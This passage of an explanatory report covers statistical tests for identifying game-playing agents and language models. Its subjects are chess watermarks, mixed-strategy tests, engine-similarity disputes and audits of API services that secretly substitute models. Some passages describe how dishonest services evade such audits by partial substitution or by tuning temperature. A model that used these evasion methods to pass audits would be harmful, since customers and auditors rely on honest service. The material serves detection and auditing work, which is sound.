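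A similar problem arises if the developer gives each customer a separate key to trace leaks or misuse of the engine. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) warns that false detections can grow rapidly when there are many user identities or the text is short. If an investigator tests one honest record against 10,000 customers' keys, the chance that at least one key reaches z = 4 is about 27%. The investigator can either name the suspected customer before testing or divide the allowed false-positive rate for each key by 10,000.

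The key must also stay secret, since a player who knows the green lists can play green moves without using the engine. Even if the key never leaks, an honest player can learn some green moves by studying with the marked engine at home. Players routinely prepare with engines, and the rules allow it. Suppose a player has 20 games of 40 moves each and played 10 memorised engine moves in each game, all in different positions. If half of the memorised moves are green, the player will have about 50 more green moves than expected, and their average z-score will be about 4.1.

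Wrong-key calibration can't prevent this false accusation, because the moves do depend on the key. The investigator has to leave out positions that the player could have prepared. This is harder than leaving out a fixed number of opening moves, because professional players sometimes prepare 20 moves or more and keep their analysis private.

Someone trustworthy has to hold the key, because a developer who accuses a customer or a rival has an interest in the result. An independent official could hold it and run the test for both sides. If the official later releases the key, anyone can recount the green moves and get exactly the same number, while engine match rates can vary from run to run.

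### Which moves carry the evidence

Forced moves provide no evidence in either test, because an honest player and a marked engine will both play them. Forced choices are common in text as well. Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 token choices by ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, and in about 30% of them the model gave one token a probability above 99%.

Among the other moves, the two tests get their evidence from different positions. The table compares an honest player with one who copies every move from a marked engine, with γ = 0.25 and a watermark that only breaks ties. Each figure is how many times more likely the copier is than the honest player to match an unmarked reference engine or to play a green move. When moves are tied, the honest player in this comparison chooses each with equal probability, and the reference engine lists them in an arbitrary order.

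| Position | Matching the reference engine | Playing a green move |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly forced move, which the honest player finds 98% of the time | 1.02 | 1 |
| Clearly best move, which the honest player finds 20% of the time | 5 | 1 |
| Two moves tied for best | 1 | 1.75 |
| Ten moves tied for best | 1 | 3.8 |

A figure of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The fair-play test gets the most evidence from moves that are clearly best but hard for a person to find. The watermark test gets no evidence from those moves, because the engine would have recommended them under any key. Its evidence comes from choices between equally good moves, or nearly equal ones if the watermark is stronger.

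An investigator with access to both tests can combine them. For an honest player who has had no contact with the marked engine, the colours the watermark assigns to moves are independent of how well the player chose them, so the two z-scores are also independent. If the player scores 3 on each test, the combined score is (3 + 3)/√2, or about 4.2, which an honest player has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of reaching. An outdated rating would still inflate the fair-play half of that score.

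## What happens to an agreement test when the agent randomises?

Suppose an agent often reaches a decision point with two sensible moves, and plays move A with probability 0.6 and move B with probability 0.4. An investigator has a reference copy of the agent and wants to know whether a suspect is the same agent. If the investigator measures how often the suspect and the copy choose the same move, an impostor can score higher than the agent itself.

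### Two ways to count agreement

The investigator could run the copy once for each of the suspect's decisions and record a match whenever both choose the same move. If the suspect is the agent, both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they match 52% of the time. An impostor who always plays A matches whenever the copy plays A, which is 60% of the time.

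Alternatively, the investigator could follow the chess method and count how often the suspect plays the copy's most likely move. The real agent then scores 60% and the impostor 100%.

| Suspect | Agreement with a move drawn from the copy | Agreement with the copy's likeliest move |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 52% | 60% |
| Always plays A | 60% | 100% |
| Plays A half the time | 50% | 50% |
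| Always plays B | 40% | 0% |

If the copy plays move j with probability pⱼ and the suspect plays it with probability qⱼ, the first count averages Σpⱼqⱼ. This average is highest when the suspect always plays the copy's most likely move. Predictable play therefore raises both counts, and an impostor who always plays A will meet any minimum match rate more easily than the agent will.

The investigator could instead use the second count and look for a rate close to 60%. That works at a single decision point, but totals over several points can match even when two agents play very differently. Suppose the agent plays its most likely move 60% of the time at each of two decision points that come up equally often. An impostor who plays that move 90% of the time at one point and 30% at the other also averages 60%. The investigator therefore has to compare frequencies at each decision point separately,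 which splits the record into much smaller samples.

### Moves of equal value

Lost value, the other chess measure, doesn't help either, because a player at equilibrium mixes only moves with the same expected value. If one were better, the player would gain by choosing it every time. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) illustrates this with an invented tennis player who serves left or right while the receiver guesses a side. The table shows the server's chance of winning the point.

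| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

At equilibrium, the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time. A serve to the left then wins ⅔ × 58% + ⅓ × 79% = 65% of points, and a serve to the right wins ⅔ × 73% + ⅓ × 49% = 65%. The server's equilibrium strategy is to serve left 8 times in 15, but always serving left or tossing a coin also wins 65% against this receiver. The difference would matter only if the receiver noticed the pattern. A receiver who guessed left every time would hold a server who always serves left to 58%.

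Measuring lost value can still expose a player who makes moves that the equilibrium strategy never uses, if those moves are worse. But it can't distinguish two players who mix the same good moves in different proportions.

### How much evidence each decision provides

A better test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the recorded moves if the suspect is the agent, divided by their probability under an alternative explanation. Suppose the agent chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the alternative is a player who chooses them equally often. Each A multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ten decisions with six As and four Bs give a ratio of only 1.22, even though they match the agent's proportions exactly.

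Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each decision adds or subtracts some evidence. If the suspect is the agent, the average amount added is

0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) = 0.0201

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two strategies. For any number of moves, with probabilities pⱼ for the agent and qⱼ for the alternative, it is

D = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

If the alternative is true, the likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in 31,574 chance of ever reaching 31,574, which matches the error rate of z = 4. The natural logarithm of 31,574 is 10.36, so the investigator needs about 10.36/D decisions, or about 510 in this example.

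An engine that always plays its top move is much easier to tell from a person who finds that move half the time. Each match doubles the likelihood ratio, so D = ln 2 = 0.693, and 15 matches in a row are enough to tell them apart.

| True source | Alternative | Evidence per decision | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays the top move | Plays it half the time | 0.693 | 15 |
| Always plays A | Plays A 60% of the time | 0.511 | 21 |
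| Plays A 60% of the time | Plays A 50% of the time | 0.0201 | about 510 |
| Plays A 60% of the time | Plays A 55% of the time | 0.0051 | about 2,000 |

The second row shows the impostor who scored higher than the real agent on both agreement counts. The likelihood ratio rules out the agent as the source after 21 As in a row.

In the third row, a count of A moves would reach an average z-score of 4 after only 400 decisions, but the error rate for z = 4 applies to a single test after a number of decisions fixed in advance. The limit on the likelihood ratio holds even if the investigator checks after every decision, as with the running test for chess.

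In a real game, the evidence varies from one decision point to the next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, average the divergence over the decision points, weighted by how often the player reaches each one. They prove that the average time to detect a known deviation from a stated strategy is at most

(ln b + C) / D

where b is the threshold for the ratio and C is the most that one decision can change its logarithm. With A and B, C is 0.22 and the limit is about 526 decisions. If the two strategies differed at only one decision in ten, the investigator would need about ten times as many.

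Small differences take a long time to detect. Gauthier and colleagues simulated a soccer game on a small grid in which the attacker followed an equilibrium strategy but sometimes switched to a more timid one. Halving the share of timid play roughly quadrupled the detection time. The investigator doesn't need to know the alternative strategy in advance, because averaging the likelihood ratio over a range of possible alternatives preserves the error limit. In a second simulation, in which the test wasn't given the size of the deviation, the detection time grew at the same rate.

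The investigator needs the probabilities for each decision, and in a game with hidden information these depend on what the player could see. A poker site can look up a player's cards, but an opponent who never saw the folded hands usually can't run the test.

### Testing a stated strategy

*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) proposes a two-part test that doesn't require an alternative hypothesis. The null hypothesis is that the player uses a stated mixed strategy and chooses independently in every round.

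A chi-squared test compares the frequencies of the moves with the stated probabilities. If the player made move j in nⱼ of n rounds, and the strategy gives it probability pⱼ, the statistic is

T = Σⱼ (nⱼ − npⱼ)² / (npⱼ)

A runs test then checks the order. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same move, so rock, rock, paper, scissors, scissors contains three runs. If the same moves came in random order, the average number of runs would be

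n + 1 − Σⱼ nⱼ² / n

Too few runs suggest the player tends to repeat moves, and too many suggest they switch too often. Ganzfried allows each part a false-positive rate of 2.5%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5%.

A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors for 50 rounds makes the three throws 17, 17 and 16 times, so the frequencies are almost equal and T is only 0.04. But the player never repeats a throw, so there are 50 runs. A random order of the same throws would average 34.3 runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3, which puts this player 4.8 standard deviations above the average.

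Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The stated strategy was to play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each.

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Failed only the runs test | 168 |
| Failed only the chi-squared test | 17 |
| Failed both | 10 |
| Passed both | 305 |

If everyone had followed the strategy, at most about 25 people would have failed by chance. The test rejected 195, 168 of them because of the runs test alone, so far more failures came from the order of the throws than from their frequencies. The players were trying to win and may not have been trying to throw evenly.

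### Why passing the test doesn't confirm the source

Fifty rounds give the test too little power to establish Ganzfried's conclusion that the 305 people who passed were following the stated strategy. A player who throws rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each would pass the chi-squared part about half the time. One who throws rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each would pass it about 92% of the time.

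To confirm that a suspect is the agent, an investigator therefore has to collect enough data to rule out differences above a stated size. For example, if a suspect plays A in 60% of 370 decisions at the same decision point, the 95% confidence interval for the suspect's rate of playing A runs from about 55% to 65%.

Even an unlimited record can't separate agents that use the same strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, so every program that solves it correctly will play each move with probability one third. A million even, independent throws would show that the suspect played the equilibrium strategy, but not whose program it was. In a large game such as poker, programs find only approximate solutions, and differences between these may help to identify the programs.

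### Do athletes mix their choices properly?

Economists had the same problem of low power when they tested whether professional athletes play equilibrium strategies. The theory predicts that all the options a player mixes between will succeed equally often, and that each choice will be independent of earlier ones.

*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders) studied about 3,000 serves from ten men's tennis matches. Win rates were broadly consistent with minimax theory, but players switched direction too often for their choices to be random. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that penalty takers in soccer passed the tests for both win rates and randomness. It covered 1,417 kicks and could rule out equal scoring rates to the left and right for only 2 of 22 kickers.

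Tests on these samples could have missed substantial differences. If a kicker takes 15 kicks to each side and scores about 80% of them, the two scoring rates have to differ by roughly 29 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) reports that in the tennis data, the win rates for the two directions differed by 5 percentage points or more in 29 of 40 cases, but the difference was significant in only two.

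Gauriot and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates still fitted the theory closely. Women's fitted it less well, with a clear mismatch when the receiver ranked below the median. Both men and women switched direction too often. A man who serves equally often to each side overall would follow one serve to the right with another only 41.8% of the time, and a woman only 34.1%.

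This habit was clear across thousands of matches but very hard to detect in any one of them, because each serve gives little evidence of it. Smaller studies could therefore miss it. At the z = 4 error rate, an investigator would need about 770 serves to tell a man with this habit from a server who chooses independently, and about 200 serves for a woman with it. In the men's data, each player hit an average of about 30 first serves from each side of the court per match. The runs test flagged 7.0% of these short sequences for too much switching, when chance alone would produce at most 2.5%.

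Grouping the data differently can also change the result. *Minimax Under Pressure* examines ten of the best male servers, separates high-pressure points, such as break points, from the rest, and divides serves into three directions instead of two. Win rates were unequal when the points were separated by pressure, but the differences were not significant when the points were pooled. Players also changed their mix of serves under pressure. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, for example, John McEnroe served down the middle almost exactly half the time from the left side of the court, but only 20% of the time when the score was 30–40.

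This isn't necessarily a mistake. If a receiver gets used to a good serve, it may make sense to save it for important points. The standard test assumes that a serve's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier serves, so a failed test could mean that the model is too simple. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for mistakes. It also rejects equal success across serving strategies, and calculates that most elite servers could win significantly more often with a different strategy.

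Professionals in other sports show similar habits. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analysed more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers seemed to throw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options too often.

An investigator who compares a suspect with a stated strategy therefore has to include everything the strategy depends on, such as the score and the previous moves. Otherwise, two very different players can look the same because their overall move frequencies match.

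### Cheating that leaves the frequencies unchanged

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player can secretly see the opponent's throw. If the opponent chooses each throw independently and with equal probability, the cheat's winning replies will also be independent and equally likely. Ganzfried's test would flag the cheat no more often than an honest player, although the cheat wins every round. An honest player wins one round in three, so the chance of ten straight wins is 1 in 59,049.

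A frequency test can also make the opposite error. A player who throws rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each will fail the test after about 6,600 rounds at the z = 4 error rate, even though this player gains nothing against an equilibrium opponent and has an exploitability of only 0.04.

In *Strategic Testing in Games*, Korakitis and Tzamos start from Carlsen's accusation against Niemann and ask how to audit a player against a known honest strategy without accusing too many honest players. They show why tests that look only at the distribution of moves can miss strategically important deviations or exaggerate unimportant ones, and they address both errors by basing the audit on winnings. The auditor sets a tolerated accusation rate, δ, and the test must keep the winnings that pass the audit within ε of an honest player's expected winnings. They find the best rule for accepting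 play by using a linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints.

This approach suits an organiser who wants to limit what a cheat can gain. It is less suitable for a developer trying to trace a copied agent, because a harmless preference between equally good moves may be the best clue to the agent's identity.

The relationship between two players' moves can also reveal which of them is cheating. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) describes two players who take turns reporting coin tosses. Heads moves a marker one step right, and tails moves it one step left. If both players toss fair coins, the marker is certain to keep returning to its starting point. A cheat can prevent this by reacting to the other player's tosses, without reporting an obvious surplus of heads or tails. Alon and colleagues prove that an observer who sees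 only the reported tosses can still identify the cheat with probability 1. The proof applies to an endless sequence, so it doesn't establish how many tosses an investigator would need.

### Enforcing an agreed strategy

Players who agree to use particular mixed strategies face a similar problem, because each sees the other's moves but not the probabilities behind them. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats forever. The players cooperate until a statistical test indicates that someone has broken the agreement, then switch permanently to a strategy that punishes the deviator.

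Their first test updates after every round. It estimates the probability of each move from the player's past behaviour, divides the estimate for the move just made by the agreed probability, and multiplies the results together. After t rounds, with K possible moves, the estimate for a move that the player has made N times is

(N + 1) / (t + K)

Suppose two players have agreed to play A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, but one always plays B. The first estimate for B is 1/2, which gives a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The next two estimates are 2/3 and 3/4, and after three rounds the product is 3.9. To keep the chance of ever punishing anyone wrongly below 1%, the players set the threshold at 200. The product passes 200 in the ninth round.

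This guarantee against false punishment lasts for the whole game, but Capitaine and colleagues prove that the test catches a deviator in a finite average time only if the deviator keeps using the same wrong probabilities. A player could play honestly for a long time first, so that a later deviation would take longer to detect.

The paper's second test divides the game into batches of equal length and compares the frequencies in each batch with the agreed strategy. A player can't gain much from any kind of deviation without failing the test. However, repeated testing makes false punishment eventually certain. With a 1% false-positive rate per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 100 batches and 99.3% after 500. The batches may also have to be very long. For two players with two moves each and a tolerance of 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the paper's formula requires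 about 1.1 million rounds per batch.

Both tests use only the number of times a player makes each move, so neither can detect a pattern that keeps the totals correct. A player who repeats A, B, A, B, A forever plays A exactly 60% of the time and passes. The pattern earns nothing extra while the other player sticks to the agreed strategy, so it doesn't undermine the agreement. The order matters more to an investigator trying to identify the agent. After 50 moves, the pattern contains 41 runs, compared with an average of 25 for the same moves in random order, so Ganzfried's runs test would reject it.

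## Can an unmarked agent be identified by comparing it with a reference copy?

Chess programmers have been comparing unmarked engines since at least 2010. That December, Don Dailey, in *Similarity Detector Available*, announced a free tool that measures how alike two engines play. Dailey, a developer of the engine Komodo, took 2,000 positions from random games. The tool gives each engine about a tenth of a second per position and reports how often the two choose the same move. Dailey's sample results compared the engine RobboLito with several others:

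| Engine compared with RobboLito | Same move chosen |
|---|---|
| Houdini 1.5 | 69.25% |
| Rybka 3 | 66.90% |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 | 61.70% |
| Komodo 1.2 | 59.80% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 56.20% |

These percentages mean little without a baseline for unrelated engines. Adam Hair estimated one in 2011 in *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, using a later version of the tool with more than 8,000 positions. Across all 666 pairs of 37 engines, the average agreement was 45.71%, with a standard deviation of 2.31 percentage points. Houdini 1.0 and RobboLito agreed on 71.15% of moves, which Hair put 9.9 standard deviations above average. He had picked the 37 engines because they were not highly similar, so his average and standard deviation may both be a little too low.

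Unrelated engines agree so often because most positions offer only a few sensible moves. Two engines choosing at random among three good moves would agree a third of the time, and when one move is clearly best, both will find it. Deeper searches also tend to lead to the same move. Ed Schröder's *Similarity Report 2019* therefore limited engines to looking one move ahead, so that the comparison depended mainly on how each engine evaluates a position. Engines that appeared independent then agreed on 35% to 40% of moves.

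In another part of the forum discussion about Dailey's tool, a critic argued that with enough engines, some unrelated pair would pass any limit. Hair replied that if unrelated engines agree 65% of the time, they have almost no chance of reaching 70% over 8,000 positions. But he treated every unrelated pair as having the same underlying rate. In his later data, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points between pairs, and the actual figure was four times that. Some pairs do play more alike than others, and adding positions measures the resemblance more precisely without explaining its cause.

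Two engines can choose similar moves because they share ideas, even if neither copied the other's code. The engine Onno agreed with Fruit 2.1, whose source code is public, on 67.83% of moves. Onno's programmer, Onno Garms, told Hair that he had studied Fruit's code and used many similar algorithms, but had written all of his own code from scratch. Copyright protects code but not algorithms. If Garms was right, the tool correctly detected a resemblance, but it would have been wrong to treat that resemblance as proof of copying.

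The opposite mistake is also possible, because an engine drifts away from its ancestors. Schröder's report compared versions of Stockfish released different numbers of years apart:

| Years of development between versions | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 44% |
| 9 | 39% |

After nine years, Stockfish resembled its ancestor no more than an independent engine would. The report treated a score of 60% as a warning level but described this as an arbitrary line that programmers had agreed on after a discussion. Dailey advised treating a high score as circumstantial evidence and a reason to investigate further.

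### What the Stockfish developers took to court

Houdini 6, which ChessBase sold from 2017, would have failed this screening. Houdini 4 had agreed with Stockfish 7 on 40% of moves. Houdini 5 agreed with it on 62%, and was rated 180 points higher than Houdini 4. Houdini 6 agreed with Stockfish 7, 8 and 9 on 60% to 64% of moves. But it agreed with Komodo 10, 11 and 12 on more than 65%, so an investigator who looked only for the closest match would have suspected the wrong engine.

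The Stockfish developers relied on code instead. Someone had anonymously posted the alleged source code of Houdini. According to Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, a Lichess developer who inspected it found more than 1,000 lines that were plainly the same as Stockfish's. The programmers' comments also matched, and some mentioned Stockfish by name. Comments don't affect how an engine plays, so two programmers have no reason to write the same ones independently.

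The leaked files could have been fake, so the Stockfish developers also gave the court evidence that the leaked code, when compiled, behaved like the Houdini program on sale. Comparing behaviour was useful here because the question was only whether the two programs were the same, not whether one descended from the other.

Stockfish's licence lets anyone reuse the code if they tell users about it and publish their modified version. ChessBase's chief executive, Matthias Wüllenweber, said Houdini's author had implemented shared ideas in his own code. At a hearing in July 2022, the judge appeared convinced that Houdini came from Stockfish and said it was up to ChessBase to prove otherwise.

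The parties settled that November, so she never had to rule. Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase* reports that ChessBase conceded that Houdini 6 and another product, Fat Fritz 2, had violated the licence. ChessBase also agreed not to distribute Stockfish software until 7 November 2023 and paid no damages, according to ChessTech's *Chessbase won't have Stockfish for a year* (2022). The agreement named an outside body, the Software Freedom Conservancy, to check ChessBase's future source code releases.

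### Comparing two samples

A chess engine doesn't always choose the same move when it analyzes a position again, because small differences in timing can change where its search stops. One programmer in *Similarity Detector Available* found that Houdini repeated its move in about 75% of the original positions and about 97% of a new set. Language models vary much more because they choose their words at random, so a predictable impostor can match the reference copy more often than the real agent does.

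A two-sample test avoids this problem by also measuring how often each source agrees with itself. The distance between the suspect and the reference copy is

distance = agreement within the suspect's outputs + agreement within the copy's outputs − 2 × agreement between them

Suppose the reference copy is the earlier agent that plays A 60% of the time and B 40%. For an impostor who always plays A, the distance is 1 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.32. For a true copy, it is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.52 = 0. In general, the distance equals Σⱼ(pⱼ − qⱼ)², which is zero only if the two sources choose every option equally often.

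In practice, the investigator has only samples and must allow for luck:

1. They collect ten outputs from each source. Suppose the service gives ten As, and the reference copy gives six As and four Bs.
2. They calculate the distance, comparing each output only with the others and not with itself. Here it is 1 + 0.467 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.267.
3. They mix the 20 outputs, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the distance again. They repeat this many times.
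4. They count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

If both sources are the same agent, the labels "service" and "copy" are arbitrary, so the shuffles show how large a distance can arise by chance. In this example, a shuffle reaches a distance of 0.267 only if all four Bs are in the same group, which happens 8.7% of the time. With 20 outputs from each source in the same proportions, that probability falls to 0.33%.

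Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced this approach for language-model services in *Model Equality Testing*. Long answers almost never match exactly, so they counted the positions where two answers had the same token. They used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been watermarked or quantized (stored using numbers with fewer digits).

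They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag meant that a service's answers differed from those of the official model, but it didn't show why. The company might have swapped in another model, compressed the official one, or changed how the model chose words.

### Auditing services that may be cheating

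A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested this kind of mixing. When the test compared smaller models with quantized versions, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it would flag an honest service by chance. The distance between copies of the same model could also be large, even at a reputable provider.

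*Real Money, Fake Models* audited 24 combinations of model and unofficial reseller. It used a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 cases (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

The study also tried its methods on services whose models it knew:

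| Method | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3% | 5% |
| Two-sample test | 4.67% | 18.67% |

At that error rate, chance would account for only about one of the 11 mismatches. But the check covered only three kinds of substitution. In two of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger model in the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would make little sense as a way to save money. The fingerprints of these closely related models may have been too similar to tell apart.

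A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee normal behaviour either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. The study couldn't establish why.

Honest services also differ from one another because providers choose their own temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and may discourage repetition or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore uses a broader null hypothesis that the service runs the advertised model under some legitimate combination of settings.

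The test runs the advertised model on each answer and calculates how surprising the answer's tokens are. If sₜ is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise the model would expect there and σₜ² is the variance, the answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

With only two options, the score is an ordinary z-score. In ten choices, the 60/40 agent plays B four times on average, with a variance of 2.4, so an answer with ten Bs scores (10 − 4)/√2.4 = 3.9.

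The investigator next finds the temperature at which the batch's scores average zero. This removes much of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift every answer, but a part-time substitute still leaves a few strange answers. The investigator counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, they run the advertised model under 16 to 19 combinations of settings and use the most permissive result.

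The test's highest false-positive rate on 26 honest services was 6.9%. With 200 requests, it had a power of at least 0.69 against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 experiments. Gao and colleagues' two-sample test had zero power in the main experiments where *API-TAIL* gave it the same broad null hypothesis. The test in *API-TAIL* had to allow for repetition penalties, because otherwise it would have flagged the model developer's own service.

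### Replaying the random draws

All these tests treat the agent's random choices as noise. But a computer's random numbers usually come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. An investigator who knows the seed can use the reference copy to reproduce each draw and predict the agent's moves.

Suppose the 60/40 agent draws a number between 0 and 1 at each decision and plays A if the number is below 0.6. An impostor that plays A half the time uses 0.5 as its limit. If both use the same draws, they choose differently only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens in about one decision in ten. A true copy would always match, so one mismatch is enough to identify the impostor. The last column gives the approximate number of decisions needed without the seed, at the error rate for z = 4.

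| Suspect | Agreement with separate draws | Agreement with the same draws | Average decisions to first mismatch | Decisions needed without the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 52% | 100% | | |
| Plays A 55% of the time | 51% | 95% | 20 | 2,000 |
| Plays A 50% of the time | 50% | 90% | 10 | 510 |
| Always plays A | 60% | 60% | 2.5 | 21 |

Language models can give different outputs for the same input, even with the same seed. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the hardware and how busy the hardware is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different outputs.

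An investigator can measure how serious each mismatch is between the service's tokens and the reference copy's choices. Many services choose a token by adding a seeded random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The investigator runs the reference copy on the service's text, adds the same random numbers, and calculates how far the total for the service's token falls below the copy's highest total. If the copy's two highest totals are 5.10 and 5.09, rounding could easily explain why the service chose the second token, but it could hardly explain the choice of a token with a total of 3.20. The copy always continues from the service's text, so one early mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

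In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the service was honest. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Without the seed, a test based on token probabilities needed about five to ten times as much data to detect changes such as quantization. A dishonest service could also defeat that test by adjusting the temperature until the average looked normal, but this barely affected the seeded version.

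The investigator still has to decide how much variation to allow for in an honest run. For one model, running the official version on different software caused discrepancies about as large as those from a form of compression the test was meant to catch. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main results. Even so, when they allowed for different hardware, they could not reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in this model with their standard score.

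Replay works best when the provider cooperates by using an agreed seed and disclosing its settings. A rival suspected of theft has no reason to do either. The investigator can instead request a temperature of zero, which makes the model always output its top-scoring token, but this works only if the service applies that setting.

### Altered copies and close relatives

A thief can also retrain a stolen model. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 extra examples, and their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass of 42 training steps. This is useful to a customer who wants the original model, but it misleads a developer trying to trace a stolen one, because the retrained copy fails the test even though it came from the original.

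The developer could instead test whether the suspect is unusually close to the original, as Hair did with engines. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two models was usually smaller when they came from the same family. However, the Llama 3 8B service run by the company Perplexity was about as far from the official Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. If Perplexity was running the model it advertised, its settings made a copy look like an unrelated model.

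When an agent uses tools, the software around the model also shapes its behaviour. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) tried to predict coding agents' next actions from their earlier ones. For Agentless, which follows a largely fixed procedure, the predictions were right 82% of the time. Such an agent's action log may reveal more about the procedure than about the model.

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected separate reference data for each of three coding programs. They gave each model six small tasks that tested, for example, whether it checked its changes and how it recovered from a failed command. Their method picked the right model out of 24 between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the program. When the suspect could also be a related model missing from the reference set, the method distinguished known models from unknown ones with only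 about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) found a similar gap for agents that operate web browsers. Its classifier identified the most recognisable model 96% of the time when the suspect was on the list of candidates, but it was often only modestly better than chance at detecting that a suspect was not on the list. The classifier also relied heavily on the timing of actions, which a simple delay can disrupt.

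*API-TAIL* also had its worst failure with related models. It audited services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but secretly answered 10% of requests with the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B. With ordinary user settings and 200 requests, the test had a power of 0.69 when the older model came from an independent provider, but zero when it came from the developer's own platform. In the latter case, the power rose to only 0.07 when the older model answered 25% of requests.

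## Can a randomised strategy carry a watermark, and what does it cost?

The chess watermark would make a rock-paper-scissors program easy to beat. At equilibrium, all three throws have the same expected value. If the key marks rock as green, even a tiny bonus gives rock the highest score, and a program that plays its top-scoring move will throw rock every time. An opponent who notices can win every round by throwing paper.

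Kim and colleagues' method works in chess because a chess engine only has to find the best move. A poker strategy also has to specify how often to make each move, and the scores don't contain that information. A developer could raise the probability of each green move, but changing how often a player bluffs with one hand also changes how the opponent should reply, and so how the player should bet with other hands. Kim and Sandholm consider such direct changes ad hoc, and instead add the mark while the program is still working out its strategy.

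### Training the mark into the strategy

Programs for games like poker often find their strategies through regret minimisation. The program plays against itself for many rounds and, after each one, calculates what every available move at each decision point would have earned. A move's regret is the total it would have earned so far, minus the total the program actually earned. In one common version, the program then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. If the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 3, 1 and −2, it plays rock with probability 3/4 in the next round and paper with probability 1/4. The strategy keeps changing, but its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

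Kim and Sandholm bias the payoffs that the program sees during this process:

1. Before training, the developer randomly puts a share γ of all the choices in the game on the green list and the rest on the red list. A choice is a particular move at a particular decision point.
2. The program plays a round against itself and calculates what each move would have earned.
3. It adds δ to the figure for each green move and subtracts γδ/(1 − γ) from the figure for each red move.
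4. It updates its regrets with these altered payoffs and chooses its next strategy.
5. After many rounds, the developer deploys the average strategy.

The lists cover the game as a whole, so some decision points have only green moves and others only red ones. The mark has no effect at those points, because every move gets the same adjustment. With γ = 0.25 and two moves to choose from, this happens at about 62% of decision points.

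An investigator confirms the mark by counting green moves and calculating a z-score as in chess. Unlike the chess wrapper, which can be removed, this mark is part of the finished strategy, so anyone who copies the strategy also copies the mark.

### A limit on the cost

Let ε be the average exploitability of the two players' strategies. Kim and Sandholm prove that after T rounds of training,

2ε ≤ (sum of the positive regrets) / T + δ|I| / (1 − γ)

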